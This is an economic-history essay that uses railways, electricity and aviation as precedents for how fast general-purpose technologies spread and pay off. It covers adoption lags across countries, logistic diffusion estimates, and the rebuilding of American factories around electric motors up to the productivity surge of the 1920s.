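# Railways, electric power and aviation as precedents for how fast new technologies bring economic and military advantage

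## What a general-purpose technology is, and what the three histories are asked to show

Railways, electric power and aviation changed how people made goods, moved them and fought wars. They came into practical use between about 1830 and 1914, first in a few countries and later across most of the world. Economists, historians and political scientists study them partly for their own sake and partly as precedents, lately for artificial intelligence. They use the precedents to ask how soon a powerful new technology makes a country richer or better able to win wars, and whether the country that had it first keeps its lead.

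Railways grew out of mining. In the coalfields of north-east England, men and horses pulled wagons along crude wooden rails. In 1814 George Stephenson, a colliery engineman, designed a steam locomotive. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) describes it as the first locomotive with flanged wheels to pull by the grip of its wheels on the rails. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, was the first to join two large cities with timetabled steam trains.

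In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) pick out two electric power inventions, the dynamo of 1866, which turns motion into current, and the transformer of 1886, which changes the voltage so that current can travel a long way cheaply. Between the two, in September 1882, Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying current for lamps in lower Manhattan.

Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. The US Army bought an aeroplane from them in 1909. On 1 January 1914, a Florida airline began scheduled flights across Tampa Bay, carrying one paying passenger at a time.

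### Three criteria

Much of the economic writing about such inventions starts from *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that was published as a journal article in 1995. They objected that standard growth models treated technology as an unexplained remainder and did not distinguish the microprocessor from any other electronic device. They proposed that whole eras of growth may depend on a few technologies that share three features.

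One characteristic of a general-purpose technology is pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use it as an input. The steam engine, and later the electric motor, supplied continuous rotary motion. This turned out to suit sewing, polishing and cutting, which people had done by hand, though nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

A general-purpose technology also has scope to improve by large factors over decades. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of computer memory, which cost more than four dollars per kilobit in the early 1970s and less than one cent by the time they wrote.

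Most of the theory depends on the remaining feature, which they call innovational complementarity. An advance in the technology makes it more worthwhile for its users to invent things of their own, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the technology. The electric motor saved factories some energy, but it mattered more because it let owners redesign the factory and put machines where the work needed them instead of where a belt from the steam engine could reach.

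This also gives a reason to expect delay. Better motors raise the return on designing new machine tools, and new tools raise the demand for better motors, but the motor maker and the toolmaker each pay the whole cost of their own research and collect only part of the benefit. So each does less research than the two would choose if they could decide together. Each also has to guess what the other will develop. The shortfall grows when dozens of other industries use motors, because all of them gain when any one of them makes the motor more worth improving. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that firms dealing at arm's length will produce "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. They modelled the technology and its users rather than the whole economy, so what they wrote about national growth is an inference.

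A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, that many sectors use, and that brings its full benefits only with complementary changes, such as new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and related inventions.

Many important inventions are not general-purpose technologies. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth as people adopted it. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but the bulb added nothing further to growth. Edison's first customers at Pearl Street bought electricity for lighting, which brought this kind of gain. The gain that interests economists most came decades later, from electric motors.

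### Which of the three qualify

Nearly every list of general-purpose technologies includes electricity, and Cave and colleagues call it universally accepted as one. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside steam engines, the factory system, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet. That list omits railways and aircraft, but the board was giving examples and may not have meant to rule anything out.

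Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies differ on whether to include railways. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw included them in a long list in 1998, together with the waterwheel, the internal combustion engine, motor vehicles, lasers and mass production. Their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, explains that the choice depends on whether a technology must have many uses or can have a single use that nearly everybody needs. Screws only fasten things but are in almost everything, and railways only carry things but almost every industry pays to use them. Electricity qualifies under either definition, while railways and aeroplanes qualify only if wide use is enough.

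Bekar and colleagues prefer the broader definition, mainly because a narrow one leaves about one technology per era, and they want to study how several overlap, compete and replace one another. That reason is sensible for someone building models of growth, but it does not settle whether a railway affects an economy the way electricity does.

Ding and Dafoe, who study electricity's effect on armed forces, keep the narrower test and explicitly exclude aircraft. They grant that aircraft kept improving and depended on advances in other technologies, but argue that the applications of aircraft propulsion are too limited in variety and range. As evidence, they note that people speak of the computerisation of an army but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines. The same reasoning also excludes railways.

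The test is hard to apply. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg say that the steam engine did one generic thing, rotary motion, for a great many industries, but one could reply that a railway does one generic thing, carriage, for even more. A better way to separate the two is probably by how much each changes its users' own work. A mill that receives its cotton by rail instead of by canal can go on spinning as before, whereas a mill that changes its source of power may have to rethink where every machine stands. This is still a difference of degree, since Chicago's meat packers built their business around refrigerated railway cars and could not have done so with canals. Cave and colleagues list a wide variety of uses among their criteria and still take British railways as one of their five case studies, which is slightly awkward.

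Some historians think too many technologies have been called general-purpose. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that the length of the 1998 list showed "the concept may be getting out of hand". They suggested that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions, and preferred to treat some entries as branches of deeper changes. In their account of American industry, Ford's assembly line and continuous-process chemistry are branches of electrification. In 2008 the economic historian Alexander Field reviewed eleven published lists, which named 26 different technologies between them. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all eleven.

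Field also has a more basic objection, which is to question why generality should be the thing to look for. A single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have enormous effects, while one with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have hardly any. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen never qualified, because it has close substitutes and a general-purpose technology has none. This reply is weak. Cave and colleagues point out that nearly everything has substitutes of some kind, and that gas and electricity companies fought hard over the household market in the 1930s. The problem is greater for railways, since canals and wagons had carried the same freight before them.

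Bekar and his co-authors are more convincing when they argue for keeping economic effects out of the definition. Some economists include a large and lasting effect on the whole economy, but they then can't ask whether general-purpose technologies have large effects, because their definition excludes any that don't. Lasers illustrate the problem, because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and they made many new things possible, yet they fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. Even electricity, which is on every list of general-purpose technologies, may not clearly meet a definition based on economic effects. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared its use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost, only gains that varied widely by country and industry. Electricity can therefore have all three of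 Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's features while the size and location of its economic benefits remain an open question.

Even if the strict reading is right and only electricity qualifies, railways and aircraft are still worth studying as comparison cases. If breadth and the need for complementary changes delay a technology's benefits, the benefits of railways and aircraft should have come sooner, and in fewer parts of the economy. If they took just as long, the delay probably has a more ordinary cause, such as the time and money needed to lay track or train pilots. The comparison is rough, since the three technologies arrived decades apart and in different economies. Ding and Dafoe make a closer comparison between electricity and the submarine, which reached navies in the same period.

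### Four intervals

The question "How long did it take?" has at least four answers for any technology, and much disagreement comes from people quoting different ones.

The time from invention to first practical use depends mostly on engineering. For electric power, that period ran from the dynamo of 1866 to the lighting systems of the following decades.

The time from first use to wide use measures the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an economy, an armed force or the world. By Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's figures, electric motors made up less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900. David and Wright put electricity's share of factory power at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Economists who compare many countries often use a slightly different measure, the adoption lag, which is the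 time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country or sector. The lag ends when the technology arrives, so a country can have a short lag and still have very few users.

The payoff lag is the time between a technology's first practical use and a measurable gain in output or military results. For electricity in American manufacturing, that gain came in the 1920s. David and Wright report that total factor productivity (output per unit of measured labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before that, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute the faster growth partly to electricity, but also to a steep rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended and to changes in how employers hired and organised workers.

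Wide use and payoff came close together in this case, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can come far apart. The IMF (2025) gives two reasons why payoffs come late. At first, the sectors that use a new technology are too small to have much effect on the whole economy. Reorganisation also takes time. Steam meant moving workers into factories, and electrification meant rebuilding production lines. Wider use solves the first problem but does little for the second, because a factory can buy a motor and change nothing else. In war, the payoff can come before wide use, since an army may gain from a few hundred aircraft when hardly anybody has flown.

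A military advantage is decisive if it is large enough to settle a war or a rivalry. A smaller advantage may still help a country fight. Claims about technology and power often shift from the weaker meaning of "advantage" to the stronger.

Lead time is how long one country keeps an advantage before a rival matches or counters it. It starts when the technology begins to provide that advantage, so a country may be years ahead in invention without yet having a lead. A rival can counter the advantage without copying the technology, for example by using effective anti-aircraft guns against aircraft. It is unclear who benefits from a long delay between invention and advantage. The delay gives rivals time to obtain the same machines, but it may also favour the country whose industry can make the complementary changes, as Ding and Dafoe argue about armed forces.

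All these intervals depend on the starting date chosen. Measured to 1919, when American factory productivity took off, the lag for electricity is 53 years from the dynamo, 37 from Pearl Street, and 25 from 1894, a date that Bekar and colleagues cite from earlier work on the electric era. Starting from the telegraph, as the first practical use of electricity, would add several decades. Field thinks the dynamo is the wrong starting point because the steam turbine was the critical invention for commercial power. Bekar and colleagues answer that no single machine was critical, because the technology is a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current. They seem right, so a payoff lag means very little unless its starting point is given.

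### Kinds of evidence

Adoption records show when a technology arrived and how many people used it, but not what they gained. Factory histories show how the gains came about, though only in the plants that someone chose to describe. National accounting estimates the technology's contribution to output, and the estimate depends heavily on what the economist assumes people would have done without it. Comparing places that got a railway or a power line with similar places that did not comes closest to an experiment. However, one town's gain may be its neighbour's loss, so the results do not add up to a national figure. For war, campaign histories can establish what reached the front and when, but how much it affected the outcome is a matter of judgement. Comparisons between states bear most directly on who leads and for how long, but there are the fewest cases to study.

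## How fast railways, electricity and aircraft spread: the adoption records

The simplest measure of how railways spread is the length of line open to traffic. In thousands of kilometres, national statistics give roughly these figures, counting the German states together before 1871:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | under 0.1 |
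| 1850 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1860 | 15 | 49 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 1870 | 22 | 85 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| 1880 | 25 | 150 | 34 | 23 | 23 |
| 1890 | 28 | 268 | 43 | 33 | 31 |
| 1900 | 30 | 311 | 52 | 38 | 53 |
| 1910 | 32 | 387 | 61 | 40 | 67 |

The United States had more railway than Britain by 1840 and twelve times as much by 1910. But Britain was nearer to completing its network, having passed half of its 1910 length in the 1860s. France and Germany reached half of theirs in the 1870s, the United States in the 1880s and Russia in the 1890s.

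Electricity reached American towns long before the countryside. About 8 percent of all homes had it in 1907, 35 percent in 1920, 68 percent in 1930 and 94 percent in 1950. On farms the share was under 2 percent in 1920, 10 percent in 1930, about a third in 1940 and 78 percent in 1950. Countries differed even more. In 1929 the United States generated a little under 1,000 kilowatt-hours per inhabitant, Germany nearly 500, Britain and France between 350 and 400, and the Soviet Union about 40.

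American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and roughly 400,000 in 1930. Airlines outside the Soviet Union carried about 9 million in 1945, 31 million in 1950 and 106 million in 1960, shortly after jets entered regular service across the Atlantic. By 1970 the number was above 300 million. Passengers were counted once per journey, so someone who flew every week was counted about fifty times a year, and the share of people who had ever flown was much smaller than a reader might infer from the totals.

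### The S-shaped curve

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve to the spread of hybrid maize on American farms in 1957, and others have since fitted it to dozens of inventions. Comin and Mestieri review several explanations in *Technology Diffusion* (2013). People may learn about a technology from those who already have it, so word spreads slowly while users are few. Or firms may differ in what they would gain or pay, and those with the most to gain adopt first. Both explanations produce the same shape, so researchers can't tell from the curve which is right.

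The usual formula is the logistic:

share in year t = c / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here c is the ceiling, m is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and r is the speed. For example, according to the figures in Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*, electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and about 78 percent in 1929. We assume a ceiling of 100 percent and round the 1899 share to 5 percent.

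On a logistic curve, the log odds of the share, ln(share / (1 − share)), rise in a straight line. They rose from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 in 1899 to ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 in 1929, a gain of 4.21 in 30 years, so r is 0.140 a year. The log odds reach zero, which corresponds to a 50 percent share, after 2.94/0.140 = 21 years, in 1920. Growth from 10 to 90 percent raises the log odds from −2.20 to 2.20, which takes 4.39/0.140 = 31 years, from about 1904 to about 1936.

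Some logistic curve will fit any two rising points exactly, so the curve has to be tested against other years. For 1909 it gives 18 percent, while Devine reports 25 percent. For 1889 it gives 1.3 percent, while Devine's figures give 0.3 percent, or a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors out of a total of 5.8 million. Motors therefore started from a lower share than the curve implies and then spread faster.

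These estimates also depend on the assumed ceiling. If it is 85 percent instead of 100, the midpoint moves back to 1915, the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 25 years, and the estimate for 1909 improves to 22 percent. "About three decades" is a fair summary of how long American factories took to change over, but the midpoint is uncertain by several years.

The logistic curve fits shares better than quantities. A share cannot pass 100 percent, but the distance people travel by rail can keep growing after the railway reaches them. Comin and Mestieri describe a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs, nearly all with measures that reflect how heavily people used the technology. The curve fitted 53 percent of the pairs poorly, often because the ceiling, which the curve treats as fixed, kept rising. Rail passenger-kilometres, rail freight and air freight all had this problem.

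### How long each technology took to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) contains the best-known estimates of adoption lags across countries. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The details below come from an earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which gave an average of 47 years.

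They had no list of the year in which each technology reached each country. They had annual totals, such as passenger-kilometres and tonnes of freight for railways, kilowatt-hours for electricity, and passenger-kilometres and tonne-kilometres for airlines. They inferred the year of arrival, T, from the way each total grew, using an equation that with their chosen constants comes to:

log(use) = a + log(GDP) + b·t + k·[0.3·ln(t − T) − 0.7·log(GDP per person)]

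The arrival date T is estimated from the term ln(t − T), whose slope is 1/5 five years after arrival and 1/50 fifty years after. The faster a country's use is still growing, after allowing for income and the common trend b, the more recently the technology probably arrived. The constant a absorbs differences in how much countries use the technology, so heavy use alone does not make a country look like an early adopter. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and k from American data, which they trusted most, and applied those values to every other country. They estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

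The method needs a long, clean record. For just under a third of the 1,278 pairs with more than ten years of data, it estimated that adoption came more than ten years before invention, which is impossible. The draft keeps 836 pairs.

Two later studies repeated the exercise with more technologies. Comin and Mestieri took the common values from the United States, Britain and France together. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks and renewable energy. The average lags, in years, are:

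| Technology (starting year) | Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | Comin and Mestieri, 2013 | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail passengers (1825) | 101 | 72 | 78 |
| Rail freight (1825) | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| Electricity (1882) | 57 | 48 | 49 |
| Air passengers (1903) | 34 | 28 | 28 |
| Air freight (1903) | 44 | 40 | 41 |

All three sources give railways the longest adoption lags, followed by electricity and then aviation. By Comin and Mestieri's figures, the average country got railways in the late 1890s and both electricity and passenger aviation around 1930. But countries varied widely: in Fink and colleagues' estimates, the fastest tenth had electricity within 19 years, while the slowest tenth took 71 or more.

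These lags do not show when countries got their first trains and power stations. The electricity lag is measured from Edison's station in Manhattan, so the American lag would be zero if it dated the first power station, but the draft's figures imply about 20 years. For rail passengers, the figures imply that Britain adopted the railway around 1931, a century after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened.

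Part of the explanation is that the model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions and estimates how far behind the newest version a country usually was. The method also suits passenger railways badly. American rail travel shrank late in the period, and the draft applies that trend even to countries where rail travel did not shrink. In 20 of the 60 countries, the fitted curve did worse than a flat line at the country's average. The passenger figure also fell from 101 years to 72 when Britain and France were added to the baseline, which is another reason to treat it as rough.

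Comin and Hobijn's other main finding is that newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. In the draft, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. Electricity's lag is measured from a date 57 years after the railway's, so by this rule it should be about 25 years shorter. Comin and Mestieri estimate that it is 24 to 26 years shorter. In earlier work on industrial economies, Comin and Hobijn had found a marked acceleration after the Second World War, but with more countries they found nearly the same trend before 1950 as after it.

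The trend is probably real but somewhat overstated. The draft dates the internet from 1983 and its data end in 2003, so no country could show a lag of more than 20 years for that technology. The average leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. This matters much less for railways, electricity and aircraft, which had all been around for a century by then.

### How intensively countries used what they had

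An adoption lag covers only the time before a technology arrives in a country, so Comin and Mestieri also describe a usage lag, the number of years since the United States last used the technology as little as that country does now. In 1990 Uruguay generated as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) distinguished when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries from how intensively each country used them. In their model, a late start changes the curvature of a country's adoption curve, while low use shifts the whole curve down. Over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags fell towards those of rich countries, but the gap in use is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively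 as Western ones, after allowing for income.

This can be true even though Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converge by about 4 percent a year. They tracked each technology over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri compared technologies by date of invention. The gap between countries in electricity use can narrow every year while each new invention starts with a bigger gap than the last.

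Fink and colleagues estimate that the typical country in their sample used railways at 74 percent of the intensity of advanced economies for freight and 66 percent for passengers. The figure was 57 percent for both freight and passenger aviation, and only 46 percent for electricity. Electricity reached most countries decades sooner after its invention than railways did, but the typical country lagged further behind advanced economies in using it. This may be because the uses of electricity depend on other equipment, though the figures do not test that explanation.

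### Start dates, denominators and thresholds

How much faster aviation spread than electricity depends heavily on the start date chosen for each. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from the first commercial power station, 16 years after the dynamo, but date aviation from the Wrights' first flight, 11 years before the first scheduled airline. With these dates, Comin and Mestieri estimate adoption lags of 48 years for electricity and 28 for aviation. Counting both from the start of commercial service cuts aviation's lag to 17 years and makes it look almost three times as fast as electricity. Counting both from the founding invention gives lags of 64 years for electricity and 28 for aviation. Aviation is faster in all three cases, by 20 to 36 years.

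The same problem affects newer technologies. Fink and colleagues find an average lag of 37 years for electric cars and 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks, but they date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and the mobile networks from their commercial launch in Norway in 2009. They also measure mobile networks by how many people are within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone, and electricity by how many kilowatt-hours a country generates. Part of the difference between the 2-year lag for mobile networks and the 49-year lag for electricity comes from measuring coverage for one and output for the other.

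Which of two countries ranks higher in railway adoption can depend on whether track is measured relative to population or area. In 1910 the United States had about five times as much railway per person as Britain but only about a third as much per square kilometre. Averages across countries also depend on which countries they include. Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, but that average appears to include the advanced economies themselves. Their regression separating the two groups gives 44 percent.

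Devine's percentages for factories are shares of horsepower, which are not quite shares of work done. A motor driving a group of machines only had to meet their average load, because the machines rarely all ran at full power together. When a factory gave each machine its own motor, each motor had to meet that machine's peak load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times what one shared motor would have needed. Electricity's share of national horsepower could therefore rise when a fully electric factory switched to individual motors, because that factory then had more weight in the national total. Counting electricity sales would have understated electrification, since factories generated the current for 60 to 70 percent of their motor capacity themselves between 1899 and 1909.

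How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on the threshold chosen. Devine dates the first electric motor in an American factory to about 1883. Motors took 26 years from then to supply a quarter of factory power, about 36 to supply half and 46 to supply 78 percent. Half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, but half of farms did not until about 1945. Electricity can therefore be made to look quick by counting the 20 years from 1899 until half of factory power was electric, or slow by counting the almost 80 years from the dynamo until half of farms had electricity.

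Even a perfect count of adoption would not show whether adopters gained anything. Devine describes a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, that put electric motors in its basement beside the steam engines they replaced and belted them to the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. In the statistics, the horsepower of the mill's motors counts the same as that of motors in a factory rebuilt around them. Motors already supplied about half the power in American manufacturing by 1919, before productivity growth picked up.

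Comin and Hobijn calculate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. But their calculation assumes the size of the gain. It uses productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year, taken from American experience, which means that each year of delay lowers income per person by about 2 percent. To estimate the lags, they also assume that income drives the use of any single technology and not the reverse. They defend this by arguing that 15 technologies are a small part of an economy, which is reasonable for cargo flights but less so for electricity. Comin and Mestieri attribute a larger share to adoption, finding that the arrival and use of technologies together account for 75 percent of the widening income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, but they also rely on a model to turn adoption into output.

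## How factories were rebuilt around electric motors

Electric power in American factories between about 1880 and 1930 is the usual example of a technology that spread long before it brought economic benefits. Devine used engineering journals and the debates of technical societies to reconstruct what happened inside these factories. He describes four layouts, starting with the steam-driven factory.

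### Four ways to drive a machine

In a steam-driven factory, one engine drove every machine in the building. Iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power between floors through holes in the ceiling, which also let fire spread. More belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

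The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Under electric line shaft drive, the owner replaced the engine with one or more large motors and left the shafts, belts and machines where they were. Clothing makers, textile mills and printers switched first because they needed cleanliness and steady speeds. Small firms could also save money, since small steam engines wasted fuel. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for a large factory unless wires could bring in power from a distant waterfall or coal depot. A mill could now stand further from its river, but the work inside didn't change. One Maine shoe factory kept this layout until 1962.

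In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers were missing the main benefit of electric motors. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This system, called group drive, let a manager stop one department while the others ran, and a breakdown affected only one group. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. The shafts no longer had to connect, so departments could face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that belts from a central power source could hardly have served. But within each group the machines still stood along a shaft, and the belts still slipped and kept greasy dust in the air.

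Unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, did away with the shafting. Owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and move one without stopping the rest. With the shafting gone, there was room overhead for travelling cranes and better lighting. Workers could also carry electric tools to a large piece of metal instead of hauling it to a machine. The machines changed more slowly, because toolmakers had always designed them for pulleys.

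### Why fuel was a small part of the gain

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered total cost by less than 1 percent. Even with the motors, shafts and maintenance included, Devine puts the cost of driving machinery at less than 10 percent of the total, and probably nearer 5 percent. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as belts.

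Manufacturers mainly gained output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their reports that production often rose by 20 or 30 percent, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Much of the increase came from moving materials faster. An engineer had told a meeting in 1895 that getting heavy work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it, and small electric cranes shortened that job. Machines also ran closer to their best speed, because a motor ran steadily, whereas a belt slipped under load and its pulleys offered only two or three speeds. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building, because it could now use floor space that the shafts had not reached.

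The buildings became cheaper too. A steam-driven factory often had several storeys, which kept its machines close to the engine but required floors and walls strong enough to carry them (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*). Once power came by wire, a firm could spread its machines across one floor under a light roof. Materials then moved in one direction and did not pile up between stages, so the firm needed smaller stocks of half-finished goods. Firms spent some of these savings on motors, and unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive.

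Crocker's figures probably overstate the benefits of electric drive. They came from firms that had chosen to convert and were willing to discuss the results. Owners who were disappointed with their new motors had little reason to speak to a society of electrical engineers.

### David's explanation of the delay

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous with a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989), a longer version of the argument, that people in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos. He thought both technologies needed a long transition, and factory histories show fairly concretely why.

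An owner who had already paid for a sound steam engine and a sturdy four-storey mill would gain from replacing them only if the new factory saved enough in running costs to cover its entire price. Few owners would scrap good equipment on those terms. Many instead added motors to the plant they had, which meant paying for both systems while keeping the old layout. Unit drive was easier to justify in a new building, so its spread depended partly on how fast firms were putting up new factories.

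Electricity was also expensive. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902. It then fell by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, which more than halved it in those last eight years. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones. Politics also helped, according to David and Wright, because utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could link their networks across whole regions. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57 percent of their motor capacity, instead of generating most of it themselves. Small firms that had rented shaft power along with their floor space could now run their own motors.

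Engineers and managers had to learn how to use the motors. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and had its engineers install them free of charge, since customers who only bought a motor might gain very little from it. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions. Several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models to unit drive by 1904, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

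David's remaining point is arithmetical. Suppose that a rebuilt factory needs a fraction s less input for each unit of output, and that rebuilt factories account for a share f of production. Average input per unit is then 1 − s·f, and productivity grows at the rate

s·(df/dt) / (1 − s·f)

On a logistic curve, f rises fastest when it reaches one half. Productivity growth peaks a little later, because the denominator is still shrinking then. A technology can therefore spread quickly for years before it has its largest effect on growth. Electric motors' share of American factory power passed one half at about the time the productivity surge began.

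He also thinks the statistics missed some of the early benefit, because firms first use a new technology to offer new or better goods, which output measures capture poorly.

### The surge of the 1920s

The national figures come from John Kendrick, who published productivity estimates for the United States in 1961. In his tables, as cited by Devine, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5 percent and capital input rose by 8 percent. Nearly all the growth in output therefore came from higher productivity, consistent with David and Wright's figure for productivity growth of more than 5 percent a year.

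Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, as factories bought machines faster than they increased production. It then rose by half over the next ten years, as would be expected if firms were taking out shafts, putting up lighter buildings and running their machines for more of the day. In the 1920s, the industries that gained most in output per unit of capital also tended to gain most in output per hour worked, whereas simply replacing workers with machines would have raised output per hour but lowered output per unit of capital.

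David and Wright found that the gains of the 1920s were spread widely across industries. In the economist Arnold Harberger's terms, growth resembled yeast, which makes dough rise evenly, more than mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade and still did well in the 1920s. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, and it tended to fall most where electrification had gone furthest.

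They do not think electricity did this alone. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States. The war interrupted this, and new laws then ended it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to general prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

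The two causes probably reinforced each other. In a plant where work flowed continuously from machine to machine, one careless operator could hold up everyone else, so reliable workers were worth more. Firms with advanced equipment liked to hire high school graduates. David and Wright argue that these recruits could read, calculate and keep learning new routines, though they had no special technical training.

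### Britain, Germany and Japan

In Britain, David and Wright found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Growth was faster after 1929, when Britain was building most of its national grid, and by the end of the 1930s electric motors had spread about as far through British manufacturing as through American. David and Wright infer that a follower can move quickly because the pioneer has already made the mistakes.

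Britain caught up with the United States in adopting electric motors, but its productivity never grew at anything like the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute much of the difference to labour. British apprenticeships were in decline, and the country had not replaced them with other technical schooling, while American firms had long experience of organising work around high wages.

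Ristuccia and Solomou measured electricity use per worker and found a wider gap. For much of the interwar period, an American factory worker used about three times as much electricity as a British or German one. Britain's use per worker in 1938 was roughly that of the United States in the early 1920s. The two findings are compatible because a British factory could run entirely on electric motors and still have far less machinery per worker than an American one.

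They also found that growth in output per hour or per worker accelerated at different times. In Japan it averaged 0.9 percent a year from 1896 to 1927 and 3.1 percent from 1927 to 1938. Germany fits less well. It had electrified its factories about as much as Britain, but its labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1925 and 1938, hardly faster than the 2.7 percent of 1902 to 1913. Ristuccia and Solomou blame the aftermath of the war, hyperinflation, the depression and state controls, and conclude that electricity was "by no means a sufficient condition" for faster growth. Their explanation is plausible, but they compare only four countries, so treating one as an exception makes the test weak. Their later comparison, which added France, found no general productivity boost.

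### How much of the surge electricity explains

Even in the United States, labour productivity growth may have accelerated too early to fit David's account. Ristuccia and Solomou separated the trend in labour productivity from booms and slumps, and found that most of the acceleration came between 1906 and 1924. Electric motors supplied only 11 percent of factory power in 1904, and few of them can have driven single machines. If the acceleration did begin that early, either group drive raised productivity more than David's account allows or something else started the rise.

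The size of the surge is harder to explain. If conversion raised output by 25 percent with the same inputs, the middle of Crocker's range, then s is 0.2. If rebuilt factories also spread at 0.14 a year, the speed estimated earlier for motors in general, the formula gives a peak contribution of 0.8 percentage points a year. Unit drive may have spread faster than that. But even if every factory had converted within the decade and gained 30 percent, this would explain only about half of a rise that exceeded 60 percent. Either the gains were larger by the 1920s, when more machines had built-in motors, or a good part of the surge had other causes.

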